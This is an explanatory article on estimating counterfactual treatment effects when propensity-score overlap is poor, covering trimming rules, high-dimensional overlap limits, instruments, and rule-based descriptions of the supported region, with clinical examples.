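# Counterfactual prediction under poor overlap: finding the supported region and abstaining outside it

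## What a counterfactual prediction needs from the data

A counterfactual prediction is a prediction of the outcome a case would have had under an action it did not receive. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) uses a typical medical example, estimating a person's risk of cardiovascular disease without statins from the records of a population in which some people started taking them. Nobody observes the outcome under the action a case did not receive, so a model has to estimate it from similar cases that did receive that action. Where the records contain no such cases, most models still return a number, which looks just like the predictions that data support. One remedy is to identify the supported region, the set of feature values for which the data contain enough similar cases under every action compared. Outside that region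 the system abstains, which means it gives no prediction and passes the case to a person or to usual practice.

### Potential outcomes, effects and assumptions

Write X for the features recorded about a case before anyone acts, A for the action (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and Y for the outcome. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if treated and Y(0) if not. The record holds only the one that matches the action taken. The individual treatment effect (ITE) of case i is the difference between its own two potential outcomes:

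τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

One of the two terms is always missing, so analysts usually settle for an average. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference among cases with the same recorded features:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) and the individual treatment effect can differ even in sign, though much of the machine-learning literature uses the terms interchangeably. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, simulates a population in which an unrecorded trait changes how people respond to treatment. In one setting, the CATE is +1 for everybody, but individual effects vary so widely that about 36 percent are negative.

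The propensity score is the probability that a case with given features received the treatment:

e(x) = Pr(A = 1 | X = x)

Estimating a CATE from records of ordinary practice rests on two assumptions about how cases came to receive their actions. Ignorability holds when, among cases with the same recorded features, the action is independent of the potential outcomes:

Y(1), Y(0) ⊥ A | X

In practice this requires the features to include everything that affects both the choice of action and the outcome; the usual name for its failure is hidden confounding. Overlap, also called positivity, holds when cases with given features had a real chance of receiving each action:

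0 < e(x) < 1 for every x of interest

Overlap and ignorability need different checks, although some authors treat overlap as part of ignorability. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025) explain in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* that an analyst can partly assess overlap from the data but has to rely on knowledge of the subject to judge ignorability.

If both hold, and each recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the action taken, the CATE becomes a difference between two averages of observed outcomes:

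τ(x) = E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x]

When no case with features x received the treatment, the first average runs over an empty set and has no value.

### An example with one empty group

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 350 of whom took a drug. The features are age and kidney function, and the outcome is recovery. Ignorability holds, so overlap is the only difficulty. Effects are percentage-point changes in the recovery rate.

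| Patients | Treated | Untreated | Propensity score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70, normal kidneys | 200 | 200 | 0.50 | +10 |
| 70 or over, normal kidneys | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | +10 |
| Under 70, impaired kidneys | 50 | 150 | 0.25 | −5 |
| 70 or over, impaired kidneys | 0 | 200 | 0 | unknown |

A figure for the last row has to come from a model. An additive model starts from the effect of +10 in younger patients with normal kidneys. It adds nothing for age, because the effect is the same in both groups with normal kidneys, and subtracts 15 for impaired kidneys. For an older patient with impaired kidneys, it predicts 10 + 0 − 15 = −5. A second model adds an interaction term of −25 that applies only to treated patients who are older and have impaired kidneys, so it predicts −30. None of the 1,000 records comes from such a patient, so the extra term doesn't change the predictions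 for those records, and the two models fit equally well.

A term of +25 would also fit and gives an effect of +20, which changes the advice from against the drug to for it. If 60 percent of the 200 untreated patients in the last row recovered, using one of the three models means assuming that 55, 30 or 80 percent of them would have recovered on the drug.

The gap also affects the average effect. Across the 800 patients in the first three rows, the average is +6.25 points. Across all 1,000, it is +4 under the additive model and −1 under the model that predicts −30, so whether the drug seems to help this hospital's patients on average depends on a term that none of the records provide evidence about.

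*Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (2026) states that the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is not nonparametrically identified where overlap fails. The data do not determine it there without an added assumption, such as one about the shape of the outcome model.

Flexible machine learning does not remove the need for an assumption. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, present a table much like the one above, with 246 people in four groups, one of which has no untreated people. A logistic regression without an interaction fills the gap in the propensity score by assuming how the two features combine. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the minimum number of people in each end-point of a tree plays the role of that assumption. With a minimum of ten, the forest gives nearly the same answer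 as the regression, but with a minimum of five it can estimate a probability of zero, and a method that weights by the inverse of that probability then divides by zero.

The same instability appears in real data. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) analyses a widely used dataset that combines participants in a job-training programme with respondents to a general household survey, two groups with very little in common. The estimated average effect changed with the choice of estimator, the random seed and how much of the sample the analysts trimmed, even though every estimator already included propensity-based corrections. The paper concludes that analysts cannot create overlap that the data do not contain.

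### Structural violations and chance gaps

The empty cell in the table may be due to a rule or to chance. If the hospital forbids the drug to older patients with impaired kidneys, their propensity score is zero in the whole population and stays zero however many records accumulate. This is a structural violation of overlap, which *Feasible Fusion* (2026) treats as the normal consequence of rule-based treatment. If doctors do sometimes prescribe the drug to such patients, but none who received it are among the 200, the sample has a chance gap. Zivich and colleagues write the population condition as Pr(A = a | X = x) ≥ ε > 0 for some small ε, and the sample condition as the observed share of cases with features x that received action a being above zero. Because chance can also leave a cell empty, an empty cell does not prove a structural violation.

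Stroke care has examples of both kinds of gap. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, note that under current guidelines patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke generally do not qualify for clot-dissolving drugs. They describe comparing those drugs with mechanical clot removal after 24 hours as "extrapolating into emptiness". A registry has a chance gap if it happens to include younger and older patients who had mechanical clot removal but none aged 70 to 73. They accept cautious interpolation across a gap like this, which has data on either side. They consider extrapolation risky when a chance gap is at the edge of the data, and prefer to restrict the sample.

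Whether a positivity violation is structural can be unclear, because medical rules are seldom absolute. Patients with a penicillin allergy sometimes get penicillin by mistake, so their propensity score is not exactly zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this violation as structural, and they say it takes subject knowledge to judge whether such mistakes are common enough, or the comparison interesting enough, to matter. Boyer and colleagues observe that positivity problems may also be common in the datasets people use to build prediction models, because those datasets often serve several purposes and nobody assembled them with eligibility for treatment in mind.

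Patient counts alone cannot show whether a group has no treated patients by chance or because of a prescribing rule, so someone has to ask how the hospital prescribes. If doctors gave the drug to 1 percent of older patients with impaired kidneys, a sample of 200 such patients would contain no treated patient about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, more records would eventually help, but collecting 50 treated patients in that group would take about 5,000 such patients, or 25,000 patients overall. If a rule is responsible, more records from the same hospital would not help, and the data have to come from somewhere with a different prescribing practice.

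An earlier period can supply the missing comparison patients. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes Dutch patients with head and neck cancer who received proton therapy only if a model predicted that it would lower their risk of swallowing problems by more than 10 percentage points compared with photon therapy, the standard radiation treatment. In the paper's worked example, which uses synthetic data, 93 patients qualified and 207 did not. Because the rule was deterministic, patients with the same treatment plans and history never received different treatments in those years. To predict how the 93 would have fared on photons, the paper uses a model fitted to 750 patients from the years before proton therapy arrived, when everyone received photons. This restores the comparison but assumes that the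 risk under photon therapy for a given kind of patient did not change between the two periods.

### Unfamiliar cases and two kinds of uncertainty

A patient can also fall outside the supported region by being unlike anyone in the data. The hospital has records of 200 patients similar to a 75-year-old with impaired kidneys, but none of them took the drug, so the records show fairly well how such patients do without it and not how they do with it. If all the records concern adults, they contain no outcomes for patients like a nine-year-old, with or without the drug. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, call the child's case covariate shift and distinguish it from a failure of overlap, but they also show that in both cases a model receives an input unlike its training data. This is true only of the model of treated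 outcomes for the 75-year-old, but of both the treated and untreated models for the child. The distinction matters when building a filter, because a fitted propensity model may well return 0.5 for the child, which would pass a check for overlap.

In both cases the problem is epistemic uncertainty, which more of the right data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes that remains however much data of the same kind is collected. If 60 percent of untreated older patients with impaired kidneys recover, we could know that rate exactly and still not know whether the next patient will recover. The epistemic uncertainty about the rate itself is modest, since 200 patients are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. But there is no direct evidence from this group about the recovery rate on the drug. The drug's effect is the difference between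 the two rates, so uncertainty about the rate on the drug makes the effect uncertain too.

That definition needs the words "the right data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. It argues that some of this uncertainty remains however much data comes from the same source, and that only observations from elsewhere can remove it. The uncertainty that a prescribing rule creates is of this kind.

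### Why accuracy on held-out data misses the problem

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, records they set aside before fitting. Suppose they set aside 200 of the 1,000 patients at random. About 40 will be older patients with impaired kidneys, all untreated. The model that predicts an effect of −5 for this group and the model that predicts −30 make the same predictions for all 200 recorded outcomes, so they get the same score. The test measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the actions people actually took, so a model can score very well even if its counterfactual predictions are arbitrary.

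Held-out accuracy is a weak guide to how well a model estimates effects, even where overlap is good. Only one potential outcome per case is available for validation, and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, cites the resulting lack of solid evaluation as a core reason industry has been slow to adopt models that estimate effects. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, add that a model of treated outcomes can be tested only on treated cases, which may differ systematically from the untreated cases whose counterfactuals it must predict. They also show that errors in the two outcomes can cancel or add up. A model that overestimates the treated outcome by 2 points and underestimates the untreated one by 2 misses the effect by 4 points, while a model that overestimates both by 5 gets the effect exactly right despite scoring worse on held-out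 outcomes.

Reweighting the test data helps with part of this. Boyer and colleagues weight each test error by one over the probability of the action received, so a treated younger patient with impaired kidneys, whose propensity score is 0.25, counts four times. The method corrects for uneven treatment, but it assumes positivity and cannot correct for a group in which nobody was treated, such as the last row of the table. In a plain weighted sum, that group's patients add nothing to the error under treatment, as though the model's predictions for them were perfect.

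A model's accuracy in one group is only limited evidence that it will be accurate in a similar group. In the radiotherapy case, the photon model's average error among later patients who received photons was 0.0 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Meijerink and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because the model was meant for the patients selected for protons, who could differ systematically from those who received photons.

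### When an error injures someone

In medicine, a wrong counterfactual prediction can harm the patient, and poor test accuracy, the usual warning sign, may never appear. Doctors can also extend a treatment past its evidence without a model, as they did with the heart drug spironolactone. The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study, a trial published in 1999, found that the drug reduced deaths in severe heart failure. Spironolactone can also raise blood potassium to dangerous levels (hyperkalemia), particularly in people with poor kidney function. *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that the trial excluded patients whose serum creatinine, a marker of failing kidneys, was above 2.5 mg/dL. Among enrolled patients, severe hyperkalemia affected 2 percent of those on the drug and 1 percent of those on placebo. The review *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* gives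 these figures and cites an American study of prescribing around the time of the trial's publication, in which 31 percent of cases did not meet the trial's kidney or potassium criteria.

*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004) examined linked records of more than 1.3 million people in Ontario aged 66 or over. Among patients recently hospitalized for heart failure who were taking ACE inhibitors, another heart drug that can raise potassium, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Hospital admissions for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000. The study estimated 560 additional admissions and 73 additional hospital deaths in 2001, and found no significant fall in deaths from all causes. These trends over time show an association, and they do not separate patients the Aldactone trial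 would have excluded from patients it would have accepted but whose potassium was not checked often enough.

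## Measuring overlap with propensity scores

Before fitting a model, a team has to decide whether its records can answer the question. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) sets out preconditions for a system that recommends treatments. The system should address a single decision at a well-defined moment and use only information available by then. The treatments should be few, because a long list leaves few cases for each, and they should in principle be suitable for most of the patients. Clinicians should regard the outcome as meaningful, and there should be no clear guidelines for the decision.

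The condition about guidelines is needed because a clear guideline, like the hospital's prescribing rule, leaves almost no outcomes under the alternative treatment. Without a guideline, different doctors give similar patients different treatments. Gutman and colleagues apply their framework to one such decision, the dose of diuretics for heart-failure patients whose kidneys start to fail.

If a precondition fails, the team can redefine the decision, compare fewer treatments or narrow the population. If none of that helps, it should stop. Gutman and colleagues call this an "exit point". If a rule forbids the drug to older patients with impaired kidneys, the hospital in the earlier example could still build a system for its other three groups. If the hospital instead gave the drug to everyone with impaired kidneys and to nobody else, no group would contain both treated and untreated patients,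 and the team would have no reason to continue with those records.

### Fitting and checking the propensity model

A propensity model is an ordinary classifier that predicts the action from the features. Gutman and colleagues recommend fitting and comparing several kinds, such as gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

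A common measure of how well propensity scores separate treated from untreated cases is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen treated case has a higher score than a randomly chosen untreated one. An AUROC near 1 is excellent for a diagnostic test, but for a propensity model it suggests that few cases could have been either treated or left untreated. A moderate AUROC does not prove overlap, though. In the hospital example, the true propensity scores have an AUROC of 0.72, yet a fifth of the patients have a score of zero.

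Calibration is a more useful check. In *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023) call a model calibrated if its predicted treatment probabilities match how often people are treated. For example, among people with a predicted probability of 90 percent, 90 percent received the treatment. They prove that common estimators that weight by the inverse of the score need this property to be unbiased. A filter needs it too, because patients whose true score is 0.03 will pass a cut-off of 0.1 if the model returns 0.15 for them.

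A calibrated model can still hide a group without overlap. Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, split the squared error of an estimated score ê into two parts:

E[(ê − e)²] = E[Var(e | ê)] + E[(E[e | ê] − ê)²]

The first term measures how much the true scores vary among cases with the same estimate, and the second is the calibration error. A model that gave all 1,000 patients in the hospital example a score of 0.35 would be perfectly calibrated, because 350 of them took the drug. Its typical error would still be 0.2, and it would pass all 200 patients in the group that nobody treated. Calibration is therefore worth checking within clinically important groups as well as overall.

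If calibration is poor, a second model can correct the scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to corrected ones, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Klaassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which recalibration helped boosted trees a lot and logistic regression very little. In their own simulations, recalibration made flexible models more stable and did no harm as long as the data were suitably split between fitting and calibration.

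Isotonic regression can mislead anyone looking for gaps in overlap. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* explains that if the case with the lowest raw score in the calibration data is untreated, its corrected score is exactly zero.

A zero from this method can therefore come from a single untreated patient rather than a prescribing rule. The method also overfits when the calibration set is small, according to the same 2024 paper.

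Low scores are hard to verify by any method. If a model correctly gives 200 patients a score of 0.02, the expected number of treated patients is four, but by chance the actual number will be anywhere from one to eight about 96 percent of the time. An analyst could not use these data to distinguish a true score of 0.02 from one of 0.01 or 0.03.

The next step is to plot the scores of treated and untreated cases on the same axis. If the two distributions largely coincide, the team may need to exclude only a few cases. If they share a middle range but have long separate tails, it should exclude the tails. If they sit at opposite ends, Gutman and colleagues advise reconsidering the research question, since probably no statistical method can produce reliable recommendations from such data. This is a second point at which the team can stop before modelling any outcome.

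Gutman and colleagues also check the results with clinicians. They ask whether doctors use the features that drive the scores, and whether doctors treat patients with extreme scores in only one way. If the results surprise a clinician, the data may contain an error or be missing a feature.

### Why extreme scores hurt

Take a group of N cases with the same features and propensity score e. About Ne of them received the treatment and N(1 − e) did not. If outcomes have variance σ² under both actions, the variance of the estimated effect in the group is the sum of the variances of the two averages:

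σ²/(Ne) + σ²/(N(1 − e)) = (σ²/N) × 1/(e(1 − e))

The factor 1/(e(1 − e)) is smallest at e = 0.5 and grows without limit as e approaches 0 or 1. The table applies it to a group of 200 patients, assuming that 60 percent recover whether or not they take the drug.

| Propensity score | 1/(e(1 − e)) | Treated patients | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 100 | 7 points |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 50 | 8 points |
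| 0.10 | 11.1 | 20 | 12 points |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2 | 35 points |

Errors in the estimated score also matter more near 0 and 1. An estimator that weights treated cases by 1/e gives a case with a score of 0.02 a weight of 50. If the model estimates 0.01 instead, the weight doubles to 100. At a score of 0.50, the same 0.01 error changes the weight by only about 2 percent.

### Crump's rule and the cut-off of 0.1

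Analysts have long dropped cases with extreme propensity scores, usually at a cut-off chosen by judgement. In *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009) worked out which cases to keep for the most precise estimate of an average effect. Dropping cases shrinks the sample, which raises the variance, but it also removes the cases that add most to the variance.

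The best balance has a simple form. Write k for a case's value of 1/(e(1 − e)), and S for the sum of k over the n cases kept. The variance of the average effect is proportional to S/n². Adding one more case changes this to (S + k)/(n + 1)², which for large n is an improvement only if k is less than 2S/n, twice the average among the cases already kept. The cut-off α therefore solves

1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × E[k | k ≤ 1/(α(1 − α))]

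and the analyst keeps cases with scores between α and 1 − α. If no case has a k above twice the overall average, the analyst keeps everyone. In practice, one can sort the cases by k, compute S/n² for every possible stopping point and choose the smallest.

In the hospital example, the three groups with both treated and untreated patients have an average k of 4.33. Twice that is 8.67, which corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.13. The rule keeps these three groups, whose scores are either 0.50 or 0.25, and drops the fourth.

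This form of the rule assumes that outcomes have the same variance in every group and under both actions. But it needs no outcome data, so an analyst cannot use it to pick the sample with the most favorable effect.

The common advice to keep only units with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 approximates this rule. In *Moving the Goalposts*, the working paper behind the article, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) calculated the optimal cut-off for a range of Beta distributions of the score, including bell-shaped, skewed and U-shaped ones. Across these, a fixed cut-off of 0.1 gave a variance at most 4 percent above the optimum, while a cut-off of 0.01 could give a considerably higher variance.

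The optimal cut-off in a real dataset can differ considerably from 0.1. For the job-training data described earlier, Crump and colleagues obtained 0.066. In the year before the programme, participants had earned about $1,500 on average and the survey respondents about $19,000, so the rule kept only 312 of 2,675 people. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) obtained cut-offs of 0.026 and 0.974, which removed 33 percent of the untreated cases but only 8 percent of the treated, or 32 percent of the whole sample.

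Crump's rule optimises the precision of an average, which is a weak basis for deciding whether to make a prediction for an individual case. Its cut-off depends on the mix of scores, so it stays the same if the dataset grows tenfold and the mix doesn't change. But a group of 200 patients with a score of 0.05 would then grow to 2,000, with about 100 treated patients instead of 10, and a prediction that had little support might now have enough. Gutman and colleagues advise considering the number of features and the number of patients under each treatment in the sparse regions when setting the lower and upper cut-offs. They used the training data to choose cut-offs of 0.21 and 0.9, and 461 of 530 test patients fell between them.

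### Trimming a study and withholding a prediction

Trimming, or dropping cases with extreme scores, changes the population for which a study estimates the average effect. In the hospital example, this could mean estimating it for the first three groups instead of all 1,000 patients. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) says this "moves the goalpost" towards a subpopulation in which both treatments are common. In the simulations of *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), untrimmed estimates had wide intervals that fluctuated around the true average, while trimmed estimates drifted away from it as the region without overlap grew. Crump and colleagues recommend reporting both the full-sample estimate and the more precise subpopulation estimate.

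A system that withholds individual predictions does not have this problem, because it estimates outcomes for patients with particular features rather than an average for everyone. Excluding some patients doesn't change what it estimates for the others. Gutman and colleagues give two reasons for withholding recommendations from patients with extreme scores: the data cannot support a reliable counterfactual for them, and doctors who always treat such patients the same way seldom need advice. The second reason is weaker, since doctors who all choose the same treatment can all be wrong, but a model trained on records of their practice is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Because withholding leaves some patients without an answer, Gutman and colleagues also check whether vulnerable groups have extreme scores more often than others.

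The two practices also use the propensity model differently. After trimming, *Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) refits the model to the remaining cases and uses the new scores as weights. New patients come from the whole population, so a working system also has to keep the original model to decide which of them to exclude.

A third practice, bounding, keeps every case but replaces extreme scores with less extreme ones. Mondol and Karim (2024), in *Towards robust causal inference in epidemiologic research*, use it for 5,735 intensive-care patients, with a lower bound of 5/(√n log n). For the full sample that is about 0.0076, so no treated patient gets a weight above about 131. Bounding stabilises the estimate, but it adds no evidence about patients who had almost no chance of one treatment. A filter should therefore apply its cut-offs to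 the scores before bounding, because a score raised to the lower bound may look like real overlap.

### Why more features mean less overlap

Analysts usually add features to make ignorability more believable, because a recorded confounder is no longer hidden, but these features also make treatment easier to predict. Suppose treated and untreated groups are the same size, and a patient has each of several independent traits with probability 60 percent in the treated group and 40 percent in the untreated. Knowing one trait moves the propensity score only from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4. With 100 such traits, none seriously imbalanced on its own, a classifier can identify the treatment correctly about 98 percent of the time, and only about 6 percent of patients have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

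D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a general version of this. They study strict overlap, which requires every score to lie between some fixed η and 1 − η, and which many modern estimators need for their guarantees. For two groups of equal size and p uncorrelated features, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within the groups, strict overlap implies

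average difference in means ≤ √((1/(η(1 − η)) − 4)/p)

With η = 0.1 the limit is 0.84 standard deviations for 10 features, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. Strict overlap with 1,000 such features requires groups almost as well balanced as in a randomised trial.

Trimming discards more cases for the same reason. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases with scores between η and 1 − η cannot exceed (1 − accuracy)/η, where accuracy is how often the best possible classifier predicts treatment correctly. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time on new cases, at most half the cases can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. At 98 percent the limit is a fifth. A team can use this bound to quickly estimate the largest share of its population that a system could serve.

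This result does not rule out strict overlap for every large feature set. When features are strongly correlated, a hundred of them may carry little more information than a few, and the limit on the average difference need not shrink. Strict overlap can also hold if treatment depends on only a few of the features. That is plausible for many medical decisions, since Gutman and colleagues point out that people typically weigh a limited number of factors. But relying on this requires ignorability to hold given those few features alone. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tension between overlap and ignorability. A larger sample does not remove it, because D'Amour and colleagues' limits apply to the population itself.

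### Features that predict only the treatment

Some features, such as instruments, reduce overlap without making ignorability more plausible. An instrument is a feature that affects the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose two surgeons share a ward, patients arrive regardless of who is on duty, and the surgeons' results are equally good. One operates on 95 percent of patients of a certain kind and the other on 5 percent. A model that includes the surgeon's name gives these patients scores of 0.95 or 0.05, and a cut-off of 0.1 excludes them all. If each surgeon sees the same number of these patients, a model without the name gives them all a score of 0.5. The second model is the better guide, because the surgeons' disagreement makes the two treatments comparable.

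Choi and Brookhart (2025), in *Modeling Versus Balancing Approaches to Addressing Instrumental Variables in Weighting*, measured how instruments affect propensity scores and estimation error in simulations with 500 patients. In a setting with 20 correlated features, two of them instruments, making the instruments stronger raised the share of scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 from 16 to 37 percent. Including the strong instruments in the model made the mean squared error of the estimated average effect 3.8 times that of a model with only the right features. Adding the irrelevant features raised that ratio to 4.8.

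Adjusting for an instrument can also increase bias. If a hidden confounder affects treatment, the adjustment removes some of the variation in treatment that is unrelated to that confounder. The confounder then accounts for a larger proportion of the remaining variation, as *Frameworks for estimating causal effects in observational settings* explains.

Choi and Brookhart compared several remedies. The outcome-adaptive lasso fits the propensity model with a heavier penalty on features that have little association with the outcome. In the setting above, it cut the error from 3.8 to 2.4 times the benchmark. Stable balancing weights, which balance the features directly while varying as little as possible, cut it to 0.8 times. But they produce no propensity scores, so a team that uses them to estimate an average effect still needs another method to decide which individual cases to answer.

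An algorithm alone cannot settle the choice of features. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* warns that confounders are hard to tell from instruments, and that features only weakly linked to the outcome can amplify bias too. Dropping a strong predictor of treatment by mistake may remove a confounder, and the scores may then show good overlap even though the comparison is biased. Gutman and colleagues recommend drawing a causal diagram with clinicians that includes factors missing from the records, and leaving instruments and anything that happens after treatment out of the features.

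Even with well-chosen features, cut-offs on the score can let through a patient unlike anyone in the data, such as the nine-year-old in the earlier example. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, 2020) therefore also require a case to fall within a compact region that holds most of the data.

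## Describing the supported region in terms people can check

Even in randomised data, some patients resemble almost nobody else. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) uses data from several countries in which aspirin was assigned at random. The estimated propensity scores cluster tightly around 0.5, yet some combinations of country and patient features are rare. Whether aspirin seemed to work equally well in every country depended on how strictly the analysis excluded these combinations.

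A range of scores is also hard to understand as a description of patients. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) illustrates this with 1,507 patients who had severe sepsis, an infection that causes organ failure, some of whom went to intensive care and others to an ordinary ward. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, the study population is everyone for whom a logistic function of 3.5 − 0.0049 × age + 0.069 × comorbidity index − 0.46 × lactate − 0.12 × severity score lies between those values. A doctor can't tell from this formula which patients the results apply to. A clear description matters more when the filter removes most of the data, as it did with the job-training data.

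### The overlap set

Oberst and colleagues define the supported region as the intersection of two sets. One contains the places where data are dense, and the other contains the places where every action has a reasonable probability:

S(α) = the set of smallest volume that holds at least a share α of the data

B(ε) = {x : Pr(A = a | X = x) > ε for every action a}

O(α, ε) = S(α) ∩ B(ε)

Here α is a share of the data, not a propensity cut-off as in Crump's rule. Oberst and colleagues call the propensity cut-off ε and use 0.1. When evaluating a treatment policy, they apply this cut-off only to actions the policy might choose.

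We can plot the hospital's patients as dots, with age on the horizontal axis and kidney function on the vertical axis. Treated patients are red and untreated patients are blue. S(0.98) is the smallest region that contains 98 percent of all the dots. It can have several separate pieces, and it leaves out stray dots and large empty patches. B(0.1) is the region where each colour makes up more than a tenth of the patients at every point. The overlap set is the region that belongs to both S(0.98) and B(0.1).

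The picture also shows why B(ε) is not enough. If a logistic regression estimates the scores from age and kidney function, the points with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 form a band between two parallel lines. The band continues past the last dot in both directions, so a patient far from all the data can have a score of 0.5.

Setting α slightly below 1 keeps outliers from enlarging the region. The full support of a normally distributed feature includes every possible value, so requiring patients to fall within it would exclude nobody. But an α below 1 can also exclude a small group that has plenty of data. In a database of 65,000 patients, a group that makes up 1 percent has 650 members. Half of them could have received each treatment, and S(0.98) might still exclude them all if they are spread thinly over a large volume. A team should therefore count the patients under each action in the groups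 it excludes.

### Turning the region into rules

Oberst and colleagues' algorithm, OverRule, describes the overlap set with Boolean rules, which join simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not". An example is "(age under 70 and impaired kidneys) or normal kidneys". It works in three steps:

1. Scatter artificial background points uniformly over the space of possible feature values. Find a short set of rules that includes at least a share α of the real patients and as few background points as possible.
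2. Fit a propensity model to the patients inside that region. Label a patient 1 if the estimated probability of every action is at least ε, and 0 otherwise.
3. Find a second short set of rules that includes at least a share β of the patients labelled 1 and as few as possible of those labelled 0.

A new patient is in the supported region if both sets of rules include them. Oberst and colleagues kept the two sets separate after a medical practitioner found it easier to see what each rule was for that way.

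The background points turn the measurement of volume into a counting problem, because the share of them that a rule includes estimates its share of the total volume. The first step therefore minimises

share of background points included + λ₀ × number of clauses + λ₁ × number of conditions

where a clause is a group of conditions, and larger values of λ₀ and λ₁ give shorter rules. The number of possible clauses grows exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm starts with single conditions and adds combinations that improve the objective. This search is approximate and can miss a good rule.

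The background points also have to cover every value the system could receive in use, unless the system separately checks the range of each feature. If the points span only the ages in the records, a rule excluding children removes none of them, so the algorithm has no basis for learning it. The rules might then accept the nine-year-old from the earlier example.

Rare features can also make the algorithm miss a real gap. Oberst and colleagues generated 10,000 records with ten rare yes-or-no features, each present in 1 percent of records, and twelve common ones, each present in half. They deleted every record that had both of two particular common features. Excluding one rare feature loses about 1 percent of the records but halves the volume, because half the background points have that feature. With α = 0.95, the algorithm can exclude five rare features, which leaves 1/32 of the volume. A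 rule excluding the deleted combination would then reduce the volume by only a quarter of that, or 0.008. This is less than the 0.02 penalty for the rule's two conditions at λ₁ = 0.01, so the algorithm leaves the rule out. With α = 0.98, it can exclude only two rare features, and the same rule reduces the volume by about 0.06, which is more than the penalty.

For this reason Oberst and colleagues recommend an α of at least 0.98, but the rules can still miss a gap at that setting. In a test on real medical records, they removed all men with an irregular heartbeat and checked whether the rules described the gap. At α = 0.98, the final rules included it in only 62 percent of runs. Many of the gaps the algorithm reported were pairs of rare medicines that no patient happened to have taken together. A team that already knows of an important gap, such as one created by a prescribing rule, should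 add it to the description by hand.

### How the rules compare with a single box

An older method, which Oberst and colleagues call MaxBox, uses one range for each feature. It labels patients as acceptable or unacceptable by their propensity scores, then finds the box that contains the most acceptable patients and no unacceptable ones. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* applies it to the sepsis patients. The box includes patients with a severity score from 5 to 29 and a blood lactate level from 1.2 to 5.8 mmol/L. It keeps 1,208 of the 1,507 patients but leaves out 191 whose propensity scores were acceptable. A box based on all four of the most important features would have kept only six more patients than this two-feature box.

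MaxBox has no step that finds where the data end, so its box can extend into empty space, which contains no unacceptable points to limit it. Oberst and colleagues show this on the iris flower dataset. They used two species as the groups to compare and hid the third, and the box included several flowers of the hidden species.

They also tested both methods on a version of the job-training data. Because everyone in the original randomised trial could have received the training, they counted trial participants as supported and survey respondents as unsupported. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported people a method accepts and the share of unsupported people it rejects.

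| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported people accepted | Supported people rejected | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic propensity model | 0.96 | 10% | 9% | – |
| OverRule, built on that model | 0.88 | 15% | 9% | 21 |
| MaxBox, built on that model | 0.80 | 4% | 35% | 16 |

The balanced accuracy of 0.96 does not match the error rates reported with it, which imply about 0.905. If the error rates are right, turning the model into rules lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points instead of 8. Some of the errors may also be correct decisions, because even a survey respondent who closely resembles the trial participants counts as unsupported.

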